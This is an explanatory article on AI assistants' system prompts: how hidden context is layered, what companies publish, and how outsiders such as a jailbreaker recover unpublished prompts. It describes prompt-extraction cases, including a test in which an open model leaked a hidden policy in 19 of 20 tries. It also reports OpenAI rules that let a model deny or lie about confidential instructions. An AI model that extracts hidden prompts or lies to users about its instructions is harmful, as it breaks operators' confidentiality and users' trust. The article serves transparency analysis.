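# System prompts of AI assistants: what published versions leave out and what extraction reveals

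## What an assistant reads before it answers

A system prompt is text that a company or developer places before a conversation with an AI assistant to tell the model how to behave. Users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and similar products do not normally see it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and xAI, which makes Grok, have published some of their system prompts. Outsiders have recovered others by questioning the models or inspecting the products. Journalists, researchers and customers read these texts for clues to why a product behaves as it does and what its maker wants from it. The value of these clues depends on how much of the model's input the texts cover, and a system prompt is only one part of that input.

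Each assistant is built around a large language model, a program that continues a stretch of text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model keeps no record from one request to the next, so each time the user sends a message, the company's software joins everything the model will have to work with, including old messages, into a single input called the runtime context. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its public description of how it wants its models to behave, treats this input as a list of messages, each labelled by source. The labels are "system" for OpenAI's own text, "developer" for text from whoever built the application, "user" for the person's messages, "assistant" for the model's earlier replies and "tool" for the output of other programs.

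### The layers

The core prompt, which covers general conduct, usually comes near the top, though the order varies between products. The company that runs the product writes it, and the chat window does not display it. The core prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German documentation page that gives the prompt in English, begins with facts about Anthropic's products and then covers refusals, tone, formatting and the user's wellbeing. Software fills in some details when the prompt is used. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Simon Willison (2026) found one slot for the current date and time, a few lines from the end.

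Some features add further instructions. In July 2025, ChatGPT gained a tutoring feature called study mode. OpenAI, quoted in Willison's *46 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, says the feature runs on custom system instructions that the company wrote with teachers and other specialists.

Many assistants belong to firms that rent a model rather than build one. Their software sends requests to the model through an API, an interface between programs, and their staff write the system prompt. OpenAI states that it may also insert system messages of its own, and that developers may not know these exist. In August 2025, Willison used the API to ask GPT-5 for the date, with a system prompt that contained only an instruction to speak French. The model gave the correct date in French, presumably because it had received the date in text that Willison had not written.

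Tool definitions are the next layer. A tool is a program that the model can call, for example to search the web or look up an order. Its definition consists of a name, a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs. The company or the developer writes it, and users seldom see it. The description covers when the model should and shouldn't use the tool, so it can contain much of a product's policy. In its developer guide *Define tools*, Anthropic advises writing at least three or four sentences per tool, because detailed descriptions are "by far the most important factor in tool performance". Anthropic also publishes the template its API uses to combine the developer's system prompt with other text into a longer system prompt. The template starts with a sentence announcing the tools, followed by formatting rules, the tool definitions, the developer's system prompt and the tool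 configuration.

The list of tools can grow during a conversation. The prompt in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), from the Russian edition of the same documentation, contains a notice that the tool list is partial and that a search tool loads more tools on demand.

This layer is easy to overlook. The published prompt for Claude Fable 5 had a rule about a tool that lets the model end an abusive conversation. Willison found that the published prompt for Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned the tool. When he asked Claude, it described detailed rules for using the tool and said they were in a series of feature and tool blocks that follow the core prompt. A model's account of its own context is weaker evidence than a document from its maker, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's *System prompts*, which describes the published text as one version of the core prompt.

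Memory and user settings carry information from one conversation to another. The user writes part of it, such as a preference for short answers, and the model or the software writes the rest. Since July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude's memory has consisted of separate entries that the model reads and updates as it talks. The software may also add text around what the user wrote. When OpenAI introduced custom instructions for ChatGPT in July 2023, a developer who goes by swyx extracted the text around them, which Willison (2023) reproduced in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented*. This text, which users could not see, described the user's profile as "not relevant to 99% of requests" and had the model grade its relevance before each answer.

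Retrieved documents are passages that the software fetches for a particular question from the web, an uploaded file or a company's handbook. Anyone may have written them. The software chooses the passages and doesn't have to show them to the user, though the user may see a link to the source.

A reminder is an instruction that the company's software adds during a conversation when some condition holds. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic names six, including cyber_warning, ethics_reminder and long_conversation_reminder, and says it may send them "when a classifier fires or another condition is met". A classifier is a separate model that labels requests or answers, for example as risky. The software attaches the long-conversation reminder to the user's message, so the model receives more text than the user typed. In the Opus 4.8 prompt of May 2026, Anthropic names five reminders but does not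 give their wording.

The conversation comes last, and users know this part only incompletely. Some models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI shows users at most a summary of it. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software cuts it, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts remain.

### Which instruction wins

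These texts can contradict one another, and OpenAI trains its models to settle conflicts by source. Root rules, which only the Model Spec can contain, rank highest, followed by system instructions from OpenAI, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Guidelines, which rank lowest, are defaults that even a hint can override. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing. Tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier replies have no authority unless a higher instruction grants them some. The model should collect every instruction that might apply and discard any that conflicts with one from a higher level. If two instructions from the same level conflict, it should follow the later one.

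That is the order as of October 2025. A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a rewrite around five values. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version adds a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want.

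The labels reach the model as part of its input, and the model has learned in training to give some of them more weight than others. No separate program checks each answer against this ranking. A database's password check, by contrast, runs in code, so the phrasing of a request makes no difference. A learned ranking can fail. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models do not yet fully follow the document, and gives several reasons. Training may lag behind revisions of the text, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, and cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

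The labels don't keep text secret either. In *Hidden Context Exposure*, a Chinese-language article on the Taiwanese site iThome, Eric (2026) put the same invented policy in four places: the system prompt, a block with a developer label, a retrieved note and a tool description. Eric then ran the open model Gemma 4 forty times, asking for the hidden policy in twenty of the runs. The model revealed at least two of the policy's three facts in nineteen of those twenty runs, and did so in none of the twenty ordinary runs. A test of one open model and one invented policy can't establish a leak rate for commercial products, and the developer label was only an imitation because the software had no such role. But any model may repeat text it has received, including text that never appears on the user's screen.

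### What acts outside the text

Much of an assistant's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts the model itself before anyone uses it. Training produces the assistant's manners, general knowledge and many of its refusals, so the context need not mention them. A system prompt can add facts that are too recent for training. The prompt for Claude Opus 5, for example, includes a notice about export controls and a suspension that came after the model's training data ended. In the passage, which Willison quotes, Anthropic writes that Claude knows about these events "only from this notice".

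Companies also use system prompts to fix problems left by training. Anthropic reported some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to users who talked about suicide and self-harm, and wrote that updates to the system prompt on claude.ai had largely dealt with them. Anthropic notes in its documentation that updates to that prompt do not apply to the API, so developers who use the models through the API still get the regressions unless they write their own fix.

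The length of a system prompt is a poor measure of how much a company has shaped its product. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that Anthropic's Tariq Shihipar said the company shortened its coding tool's prompt because newer models "want a smaller system prompt". He said Anthropic now tries to steer these models through context rather than hard rules. Some of the guidance may have moved to other layers, and newer models may have learned in training what older ones needed in the prompt.

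Classifiers and routing are separate from prompting and training. Routing means sending a request to a different model from the one the user chose. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, prompts to Claude Fable 5 pass through classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects. Depending on the setting, the system refuses a flagged request or sends it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user about the switch. When Opus 4.8 answers, even a complete copy of Fable 5's prompt would not explain the answer, because Fable 5 did not write it. There is one exception to the separation from prompting. When a classifier triggers a reminder, its verdict enters the context as text.

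### A refund question

Suppose an online kitchen shop runs a support assistant on a rented model and has published its core prompt on its website. A customer writes in about a leaking kettle. Everything in the table is invented.

| Layer | Text in this case | Author | Does the customer see it? | Does the published prompt show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's system message | Today's date; keep answers fairly short | AI company | No | No |
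| Core prompt | Be friendly. Discuss only our orders and products. | Shop | Not in the chat | Yes |
| Tool definition | Issues refunds. Use only after the customer has turned down store credit. | Shop | No | No |
| Memory and settings | Prefers short answers; accepted store credit in March | Customer (the preference), software (the note) | The preference only | No |
| Retrieved document | Returns policy: full refund for faulty goods within 60 days | Shop | On the website, but not in the chat | No |
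| Reminder | The message mentions a lawyer. Do not discuss legal claims. | Shop | No | No |
| Conversation | The kettle is 40 days old and leaks. The customer wants the money back and mentions a lawyer. | Customer and assistant | Yes | No |

The assistant apologises, offers store credit for the full price and says nothing about the lawyer. The apology is probably a habit from training, since no layer contains an instruction to apologise. The offer of credit comes from the tool definition, and the note about March may have made it more likely. The assistant doesn't mention the lawyer because of the reminder. Someone who had read only the published prompt would expect a friendly assistant that sticks to orders and products, and wouldn't know about the line that saves the shop money.

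The customer then adds that a manager has approved a refund of £500. A well-trained model tends to treat this as a user's claim and keep to the shop's rule, but some message might persuade it to break the rule. If the payment software caps every refund at the price of the order, no message can get the customer more than that. If the shop sent angry customers to a cheaper model, none of the seven rows would show it.

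### Three meanings of "visible prompt"

People may call a prompt visible because the company has published it, the product shows it, or outsiders have recovered it. A published prompt need not appear in the product. Anthropic has published the Opus 4.8 prompt in its online documentation, but the chat window does not display it, and in the prompt Anthropic describes the user as someone "who cannot see the system prompt".

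A product mostly shows users material that no published prompt contains, such as their own settings, the conversation and sometimes the messages sent to and from tools. The kettle customer can check their preference for short answers and reread the chat, but can't learn anything about the store credit rule from either.

A recovered prompt can come from any layer, including tool definitions and reminders, and is the only source for much of the table. But nobody has vouched for the text, which may be exact, paraphrased, partial or invented. In August 2025 Tommy Hughes extracted what looked like the hidden text that GPT-5 receives through the API, including the date and a setting for answer length. Willison could not confirm it but thought it was probably accurate, because similar wording had leaked from ChatGPT before. He wished for official documentation of everything that goes into the model.

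## What companies publish and what they leave out

### Anthropic's page and its limits

Anthropic keeps a documentation page for each Claude model with the system prompts that its chat apps have used for that model. Anthropic states on the index page that, for current models, it publishes one version of the core prompt, which some chats use when web search is off. Other chats, including those with web search on, use unpublished versions. Anthropic doesn't say how many versions there are, how they differ or what share of chats gets each one.

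This statement is probably only a few months old. Anthropic didn't mention other versions in an earlier copy of the index, so readers could easily have taken the published text for the whole core prompt. In that copy, Anthropic already referred to separate pages for each model, an arrangement Willison first noticed on 2 September 2026.

The archive's oldest entry, for Claude 3, dates from July 2024, according to Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. Anthropic leaves old versions up and keeps revising the prompts of older models. The first entry in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), the French edition of one of these pages, is dated 24 July 2026. The Indonesian edition, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), has further entries for 30 October and 9 November, although Opus 5.5 was already available by then. The October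 entry says that the safety measures on Anthropic's Fable models cover biology, cybersecurity and "LLM R&D" (research on language models). The November entry, which followed the release of Fable 5.2, no longer includes LLM R&D. The prompt doesn't explain the change, but the archive lets people outside the company see it and ask why.

Comparing versions can also show what a rule is for when a single prompt does not. The Opus 4.6 prompt told Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The rule was missing from the 4.7 prompt, and Willison presumed that the new model no longer had the habit. By October 2026 the same rule was in the Opus 5 prompt. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) follows several such rules through four versions of Opus and regards them as quick fixes. Anthropic drops a rule when training cures the habit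 in one model, and sometimes both the habit and the rule return in a later one.

The archive covers the chat apps but also leaves out Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. Even for chat, it omits the tool definitions, which Willison considers arguably more important than the core prompt for someone who wants to get the most out of Claude. When he asked Claude in April 2026 which tools it had, it listed 23, including tools for running code, searching old conversations, fetching sports results and displaying recipes. The published prompt for that model didn't include definitions for any of them.

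The missing versions matter more for some questions than for others. Suppose a parent asks how much of an over-the-counter medicine to give a toddler. Under the published Opus 5 prompt, Claude must not give a dose from memory. If web search is available, it should find the product's label, check it against an official copy and report the dose for the child's age and weight. If search is off, it should refer the parent to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. For this question, the published version covers both situations, so the parent could use it to work out why Claude answers differently with search on and off.

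Breunig compared recovered copies of the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 prompts, which contain a section on search. In the Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic set rough quotas of one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic replaced the quotas with a single sentence that lets Claude judge how many calls a good answer needs. A customer who noticed Claude searching more or less often could not find the reason in a prompt written for chats without search.

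### Rules that leave the published text

A rule can disappear from the published prompt and stay in the product. The clearest known case is the tool for ending abusive conversations. In the published Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic told Claude to remain polite and give one warning, and allowed it to end the conversation if the mistreatment continued. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic replaced this rule with a passage about self-respect, which tells Claude that it needn't apologise to someone who is needlessly rude and shouldn't become more submissive when a user is abusive. The new text does not mention ending the conversation.

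Willison uses a program to compare successive Claude prompts and an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to summarise the differences. He doesn't trust Claude to summarise instructions that may also be influencing it. Luna listed the new passage as "replacing the prior warning-and-end-conversation procedure". That is a fair reading of the two published texts, but it seems to be wrong about the product.

When Willison questioned Fable 5.1 about the tool, it described two uses. If a user asks Claude to end the chat, Claude first checks that they understand they won't be able to send any more messages. If a user is persistently abusive or harmful, Claude tries several times to redirect the conversation, then warns that the chat may end, and ends it only if the behaviour continues. The old published rule called for one warning and didn't mention requests from users, so the model was not simply repeating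 it. The model's answers are the only source for these details, but the episode shows that a deletion from the published prompt is poor evidence that Anthropic has dropped a rule.

Sometimes a company does remove a rule. The Fable 5 prompt also told Claude not to thank people just for reaching out, and not to encourage them to keep talking. Luna's summary lists these rules as dropped from the published Fable 5.1 prompt. Breunig found the passage missing from the same section of the recovered copy, which contains many of the feature and tool instructions that the published version lacks. Anthropic could have moved the rules to a block that neither text includes, but the two sources agree here, so it more likely removed them.

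Anthropic discloses its reminders only in part. The published Opus 5 prompt lists six:

- image_reminder
- cyber_warning
- system_warning
- ethics_reminder
- ip_reminder, presumably about intellectual property
- long_conversation_reminder

The prompt names six reminders but does not include their wording. It gives a purpose only for the last one, which is to help Claude follow its instructions in long conversations. For the other five, readers must guess from the name what triggers the reminder and what instructions it contains.

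In the prompt, Anthropic promises never to send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions, and it tells Claude to be wary of text in a user's message that pretends to come from Anthropic. But a student who asks a harmless question about computer viruses and gets a stiff reply still cannot tell whether the software added the cyber_warning reminder to the question or Claude would have answered that way anyway.

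### Three per cent of what?

Outsiders have tried to measure what Anthropic leaves out by comparing the lengths of published and recovered prompts. In the best-known comparisons, the recovered texts come from Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker (someone who gets models to break their makers' rules) who posts them on the code-sharing site GitHub. When Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, Pliny posted a text of about 275,000 characters, compared with about 27,000 in the published prompt, and remarked that Anthropic had shown only 10% of the whole. These figures come from a Chinese-language news article, 凤凰网's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026). The recovered text contains rules for memory, search and copyright, guidance on using a computer, and the definitions of 46 tools.

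*Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak*, a blog post by the security company Penligent, reports that GitHub displays the file as 269 kilobytes and 2,195 lines, which gives a way to check the larger number. At 1,024 bytes per kilobyte, the file is about 275,000 bytes. Ordinary English text takes up roughly one byte per character, so the two accounts are consistent. They establish only the size of the file, not whether Claude received exactly that text.

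Penligent found no public evidence that anyone had broken into Anthropic's servers or obtained customer data, although several reports described the episode as a hack. It also notes that Anthropic does not count getting Claude to reveal its system prompt as a cybersecurity risk, since Anthropic publishes system prompts itself. That reason is convincing for the core prompt, but less so for the other nine-tenths of Pliny's file, which Anthropic had not published.

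The gap grew much wider in November. On the day Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Pliny posted a text of 953,659 characters, while the published prompt had 31,881, according to 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026).

| | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Characters in the published prompt | about 27,000 | 31,881 |
| Characters in the recovered text | about 275,000 | 953,659 |
| Published length as a share of recovered length | about 10% | about 3.3% |
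| Tools defined in the recovered text | 46 | 128 |

The Fable 5.2 text has three main parts. Rules about behaviour, memory and safety take up roughly 196,000 characters, tool definitions 330,000, and manuals for 44 "skills" 428,000. A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of job, such as editing a spreadsheet or claiming an expense. These counts come from the news article, and there is no separate file size to check them against.

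The two texts probably belong to different products, so comparing them doesn't show that Anthropic publishes 3.3% of Claude's system prompt. The published prompt is for chats with web search off. 凤凰网 reports that Pliny took the long text from Claude Code, but much of what the article describes has little to do with programming, such as manuals for writing Word documents, booking restaurant tables by telephone, renewing prescriptions and dealing with traffic fines. These manuals better match Cowork, which Anthropic describes in the published Opus 5 prompt as a desktop app for "knowledge-work" by people who aren't developers. The capture may come from Cowork or from software that Cowork and Claude Code share, but the article doesn't establish which.

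Either way, Anthropic publishes nothing for Claude Code or Cowork, as Willison observed. If the text came from one of them, Anthropic had published none of that product's prompt, and the 3.3% comes from comparing the prompts of two different products, a chat without search and an agent with 128 tools.

A fairer comparison would leave out the tools and skills, since the published prompt is a core prompt and was never meant to include them. The published text is about 16% of the length of the behaviour, memory and safety rules, which total 196,000 characters. Even this figure is too low, because that total includes rules for the memory feature, which aren't part of the core prompt.

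Claude may also not read the whole text in any one conversation. At roughly four characters per token, 953,659 characters make about 240,000 tokens, nearly a quarter of the million that Fable 5.2 can take in at once. Sending all of that at the start of each conversation would be expensive. Anthropic's software can already load tools on demand in some chats. If it loads the skill manuals the same way, the instructions in Pliny's file would be real, but most conversations would use only a few of them.

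The same uncertainty affects claims about growth. 凤凰网 compares the Fable 5.2 text with a recovered Fable 5 prompt of about 120,000 characters from five months earlier, and calls the difference a nearly eightfold rise. Some of that rise may well be growth, since Anthropic kept adding features during those months. But if the earlier text came from the chat app and the later one from an agent, part of the rise reflects the difference between the two products, and nobody can tell how much without knowing where each text came from.

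### Why length is a poor guide

Even a perfect count for a single product would not measure how much of its policy Anthropic had disclosed. Tool definitions are long partly because they must spell out every input a program accepts. One tool in the Fable 5.2 text, which displays small web apps inside the chat, takes up 37,794 characters with its inputs and database instructions, more than the entire published prompt. That text matters a good deal to someone building an app, but it has little bearing on a question about a rash.

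A single sentence in a system prompt can determine whether a model gets a basic fact right. The Opus 4.6 prompt stated that Donald Trump was the president of the United States and had taken office in January 2025. Willison explains that without this sentence the model would deny it, because its training data ended too early and included Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic removed the sentence from the 4.7 prompt because that model had newer training data.

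For a user in distress, a few lines of a system prompt can matter far more than all 44 skill manuals. Breunig noticed a new sentence in the recovered Fable 5.1 prompt that instructs Claude not to tell people that self-harm works or does something for them, even when they say so themselves. He assumes that Anthropic also trains its models on this, and that it added the line because a model that has learned to be agreeable may agree at the wrong moment. Anthropic had already used prompt updates in this way for Fable 5.

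Some long passages, however, may have little effect. According to 凤凰网, commands that delete files on a user's computer fail by default until the user approves them, and the Fable 5.2 text tells Claude to move unwanted files into a folder named "_to_delete" in the meantime. If Anthropic removed that passage, Claude would be less tidy in handling unwanted files, but the files would still be safe because the software blocks unapproved deletions.

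The unpublished text can still matter to users. The published Opus 5 prompt has no rules about what Claude's memory may keep. The recovered Fable 5.1 prompt has such rules, which 凤凰网 reports forbid storing, among other things, a person's caste, immigration status or criminal record. According to Breunig, the older wording told Claude to treat a person's income, debts and account balances as sensitive. The new wording adds a long parenthesis that lets the memory keep the amount of someone's rent or mortgage payment and the name of their bank, but not their salary or how much they have saved so far. Breunig infers from the extra detail that people often discuss such matters with Claude. The parenthesis determines which facts about their finances Claude will remember, but users can't read it on Anthropic's site.

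Other unpublished rules in the Fable 5.2 text affect people who have never used Claude. When Claude phones a restaurant and a person answers, it must begin by saying that it is an AI assistant calling on someone's behalf. The text also forbids Claude to trade shares, transfer money or enter real passwords, even if the user tells it to. Publishing these rules would probably help Anthropic's reputation, so commercial secrecy does not fully explain why they are missing from the site. Anthropic may simply not have set up a page for agent prompts.

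### OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft

Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products, but he overlooked xAI's public repository of Grok prompts, which he had written about the year before. He did not name the companies that publish nothing, but his claim would cover ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app, Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot. The claim is eight months old, and a company could have changed its practice since.

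Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI publishes the prompts for its terminal coding agent, Codex CLI, in the same public repository as the code. Willison's *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* quotes a rule from the Codex instructions for GPT-5.5 that forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The rule seems to be another quick fix for a habit that OpenAI hadn't managed to train away.

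The repository also contains text that the software adds later. In April 2026 OpenAI gave Codex a command for setting a goal. The agent then keeps working until it judges that it has reached the goal or it runs out of its token allowance. The software does this by inserting one of two reminder prompts at the end of a turn, one about continuing and the other about the token limit. Anyone can read both in full, whereas for Claude's reminders Anthropic publishes a list of names.

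But OpenAI has been much less open with developers who pay to use its models. Besides the date, the hidden GPT-5 text that Tommy Hughes recovered contained a warning that software might have to read the answer. It set the default length of answers at 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, which developers and users could override. It also included the unexplained line "Juice: 64". When Willison asked GPT-5 about its "oververbosity", the unusual word for the length setting, it put its own level at about 3 out of 10. This is modest support for the recovered text, since Willison supplied the word but GPT-5 produced the number itself.

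A developer who doesn't know about a setting like that might blame the model or their own prompt when GPT-5's answers are too brief, and spend an afternoon rewriting the wrong text. If OpenAI's servers add text to requests from the API, they could also add text to requests from Codex. The public repository would not show this, because its code only determines what Codex sends from the user's computer.

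OpenAI tends to describe its instructions for ChatGPT features without publishing the text. For study mode, it listed aims such as active participation and curiosity. The instructions Willison recovered were more direct and included a rule, in capital letters, against doing the user's work for them. He got the same text using several methods and concluded that OpenAI mostly wasn't trying to hide it. If so, the company could have published it with little downside.

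Google has the same split between chat and code. Its terminal agent, Gemini CLI, is open source, while the Gemini app appears to have no officially published prompt. The French company Mistral released its coding agent, Vibe, as open source in December 2025, with the main prompts in separate text files that are easy to find. Microsoft's GitHub released Spark, which builds small apps from a description, in July 2025, and Willison had to reverse-engineer it to read its prompt. The only evidence about Meta is a general remark by Willison, which implies that the company does not publish its prompts.

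Coding agents run partly on the customer's own machine, which is one likely reason for the split. A determined programmer can often see what such a program sends, so secrecy gains the company little. Many programmers also prefer tools they can inspect and change. Claude Code is the exception because its source is closed, but Willison still intercepted its prompt in October 2025. The prompt included an instruction to look up the documentation when users ask Claude Code about itself.

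The table gives the latest evidence for each product. Several rows are based on remarks from 2025. "Nothing found" means Willison's remark implies there was no official prompt to read.

| Product | What the company publishes | What it leaves out | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, some chats with web search off | One version of the core prompt, with older entries | Tool definitions, feature instructions, wording of reminders | 2026 |
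| Claude, other chats | Nothing specific to them | Their versions of the core prompt, search and memory rules | 2026 |
| Claude Code and Cowork | No prompts | Everything | September 2026 |
| ChatGPT | Nothing found; descriptions of some features | Core prompt, feature instructions | April 2026 |
| Codex CLI | Main instructions and text added during a session | Any text that OpenAI's servers add | April 2026 |
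| OpenAI API | A statement that OpenAI may add system messages | The messages | August and October 2025 |
| Gemini app | Nothing found | Everything | April 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Prompts, as part of the open code | Any text that Google's servers add | December 2025 |
| Meta AI | Nothing found | Everything | April 2026 |
| Microsoft Copilot (chat) | Nothing found | Everything | April 2026 |
| GitHub Spark | No official prompt when it launched | Everything | July 2025 |
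| Grok | Prompts in a public repository | Some prompts in use, at least at times | July 2025 |
| Mistral Vibe | Prompts, as part of the open code | Any text that Mistral's servers add | December 2025 |

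## What assistants say when asked about their instructions

Users have no official text to read for most of the products in that table, so the obvious step is to ask the assistant about its instructions. Sometimes this works, as when Willison asked Claude about ending abusive chats and it described rules that Anthropic's published prompt no longer contained. But both the model's training and the instructions themselves may limit what it says about them.

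### Five kinds of reply

Suppose the customer with the leaking kettle asks the kitchen shop's assistant whether it has any instructions about refunds. Its instructions allow a refund only after the customer has turned down store credit. The replies in the table are invented.

| Reply | What the assistant might answer | What the customer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | It quotes the rule word for word. | The rule, if the quotation is genuine |
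| Summary | "I usually offer store credit first." | Roughly how the rule works, but not what the summary omits |
| Open refusal | "I can't go into that." | That the assistant won't answer, but not whether a rule exists |
| Denial | "I have no instructions about refunds." | Nothing reliable, and something false if they believe it |
| Invention | It quotes a 14-day limit that nobody wrote. | Nothing true |

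The customer sees only the assistant's words, so can't tell some of these replies apart. A genuine quotation and an invented one both read like a rule. "I have no instructions about refunds" is false here, but it would be true at a shop that had never written any. A customer can recognise an open refusal, but still can't tell whether there are any instructions to reveal.

A refusal and a denial both keep the rule from the customer, but a customer who gets a refusal knows the question is still open and can phone the shop. After a denial, they think they have the answer and will probably take the credit. There can also be good reasons to withhold text. OpenAI points out that a detailed policy against revealing dangerous information may itself contain that information. A denial is harder to defend, because a refusal would usually protect the secret just as well. OpenAI argues that some denials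 should be allowed because a refusal sometimes gives the secret away.

### What the companies' rules allow

Honesty and transparency is one of the five values in the Model Spec that OpenAI published in October 2026. According to Newsroom America, this means the model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is unsure of. Mowshowitz found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, but his article on the changes gives "Do Not Lie" its own heading. The detailed rules below are from the October 2025 version, so the current wording may differ.

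In that version, OpenAI treats system and developer messages as private by default. The model may usually tell users which model family it belongs to, when its training data ends and which tools it has, but it should not reveal the full text of its instructions. OpenAI compares the model to a customer-service agent who uses a training manual to answer questions but shouldn't disclose the manual's text, structure or even existence.

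In one of OpenAI's examples, a company called Acme uses a system message to tell its support assistant that it can't approve refunds and should sound empathetic when explaining this. Acme lets the assistant share the refund rule but not the empathy rule. If a user asks to see the system message, the assistant should say that it can't do that and offer other help. OpenAI counts the reply "I can't reveal the contents of the system message" as a violation, presumably because it confirms that the message exists. But if the user asks whether the assistant can give refunds, it should say that it can't. Users may therefore learn more by asking what an assistant can do than by asking for its instructions.

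The model also shouldn't let a hidden instruction mislead people. If a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the model should say that it can't answer in miles and give the distance in kilometres. Giving only the kilometres counts as a violation. This duty doesn't apply if the developer has explicitly marked the instruction as confidential.

OpenAI illustrates when its model may lie with the example of an instruction never to write the word "delve". If a developer gives the instruction without asking for secrecy, the model should tell a user who asks that it may not use the word. If the instruction is in a system message marked strictly confidential, the model should refuse to tell a user whether its instructions include the word. If the user keeps probing, the model may pretend not to recognise the wording. If the user then demands a yes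 or no answer about whether it has seen the wording recently, it may say "no".

These examples reflect OpenAI's ranking of outcomes, from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, a lie of commission (an outright false statement) and revealing confidential information. So a model that must either lie or reveal confidential information should lie. OpenAI's reason is that refusals can reveal information too. If a model refused only when a user had guessed correctly, each refusal would confirm a guess, and a patient user could piece the text together. OpenAI expects such cases to be extremely rare in normal use.

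Two passages of the 2025 text seem to conflict on when the model may lie. In the section on lying, OpenAI rules out lies that protect instructions nobody has explicitly marked as confidential, but in the section on privileged information, it permits untruthful replies to a user who is clearly acting in bad faith to trick the model into revealing its instructions. The model has to judge bad faith from the conversation alone, and a persistent journalist might look much like an attacker.

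Developers can also instruct a model to lie, because truthfulness is a default that an explicit instruction can override. In OpenAI's example, a company has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and tells it to deflect questions about which model it uses or say that it doesn't know. When a user asks, Fred says it isn't sure. OpenAI considers this correct behaviour for the model, but notes that a company using the model to mislead people may be breaking its usage policies. In its March 2026 essay on the Model Spec, OpenAI argues that requiring an explicit instruction keeps a change of factual stance "transparent and legible". That is true when the user gives the instruction, as in the essay's example, but Fred's user can't see the instruction.

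OpenAI makes a stronger promise about its own consumer products, including ChatGPT. One of the Model Spec's "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged in the new version, is that people should have transparency into the important rules behind the models' behaviour. OpenAI says it keeps this promise mainly by publishing the Model Spec, and it promises to disclose more when it changes behaviour significantly, for example through system messages. It encourages developers to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to. The promise covers what the company discloses, so ChatGPT can refuse to quote its system message without breaking it.

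*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec, describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for its general-access models, and Anthropic uses it in training. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. It is easier to check a reply against a ranked list of outcomes than against a description of good character. Anthropic accepts that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document and promises to be open about the differences, for example in its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models.

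OpenAI's and Anthropic's assistants may use what they remember about a user without mentioning it. Mowshowitz summarises OpenAI's new guidance on context as saying that the model should work such information in silently or naturally where possible. According to 凤凰网, the recovered Fable 5.2 text forbids Claude to say "according to my memory", so that users don't feel watched. This probably makes conversations more pleasant. But if an assistant offers someone store credit because of a note from March, the person gets no hint that the note exists and has no reason to ask about it.

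### How often models follow the rules

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German news site, notes that OpenAI's concession about imperfect compliance also applies to the new Model Spec. It adds that only using the models can show how well they follow it.

OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured compliance with the Model Spec as a whole by testing six OpenAI models on 596 short conversations covering 225 of its clauses. Models such as GPT-5 helped write the conversations, and at least one researcher reviewed each of them. GPT-5 Thinking then graded every reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec and a short note on what counted as compliance. A reply passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

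| Model | Share of replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

GPT-5 Thinking got the highest score, but it was also the grader and may have favoured answers like its own, although the researchers checked the grading notes against human judgements. Its lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking was about a dozen conversations. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the conversations by importance or by how often such situations arise. Some of the improvement over older models also reflects changes to the Model Spec since OpenAI trained those models.

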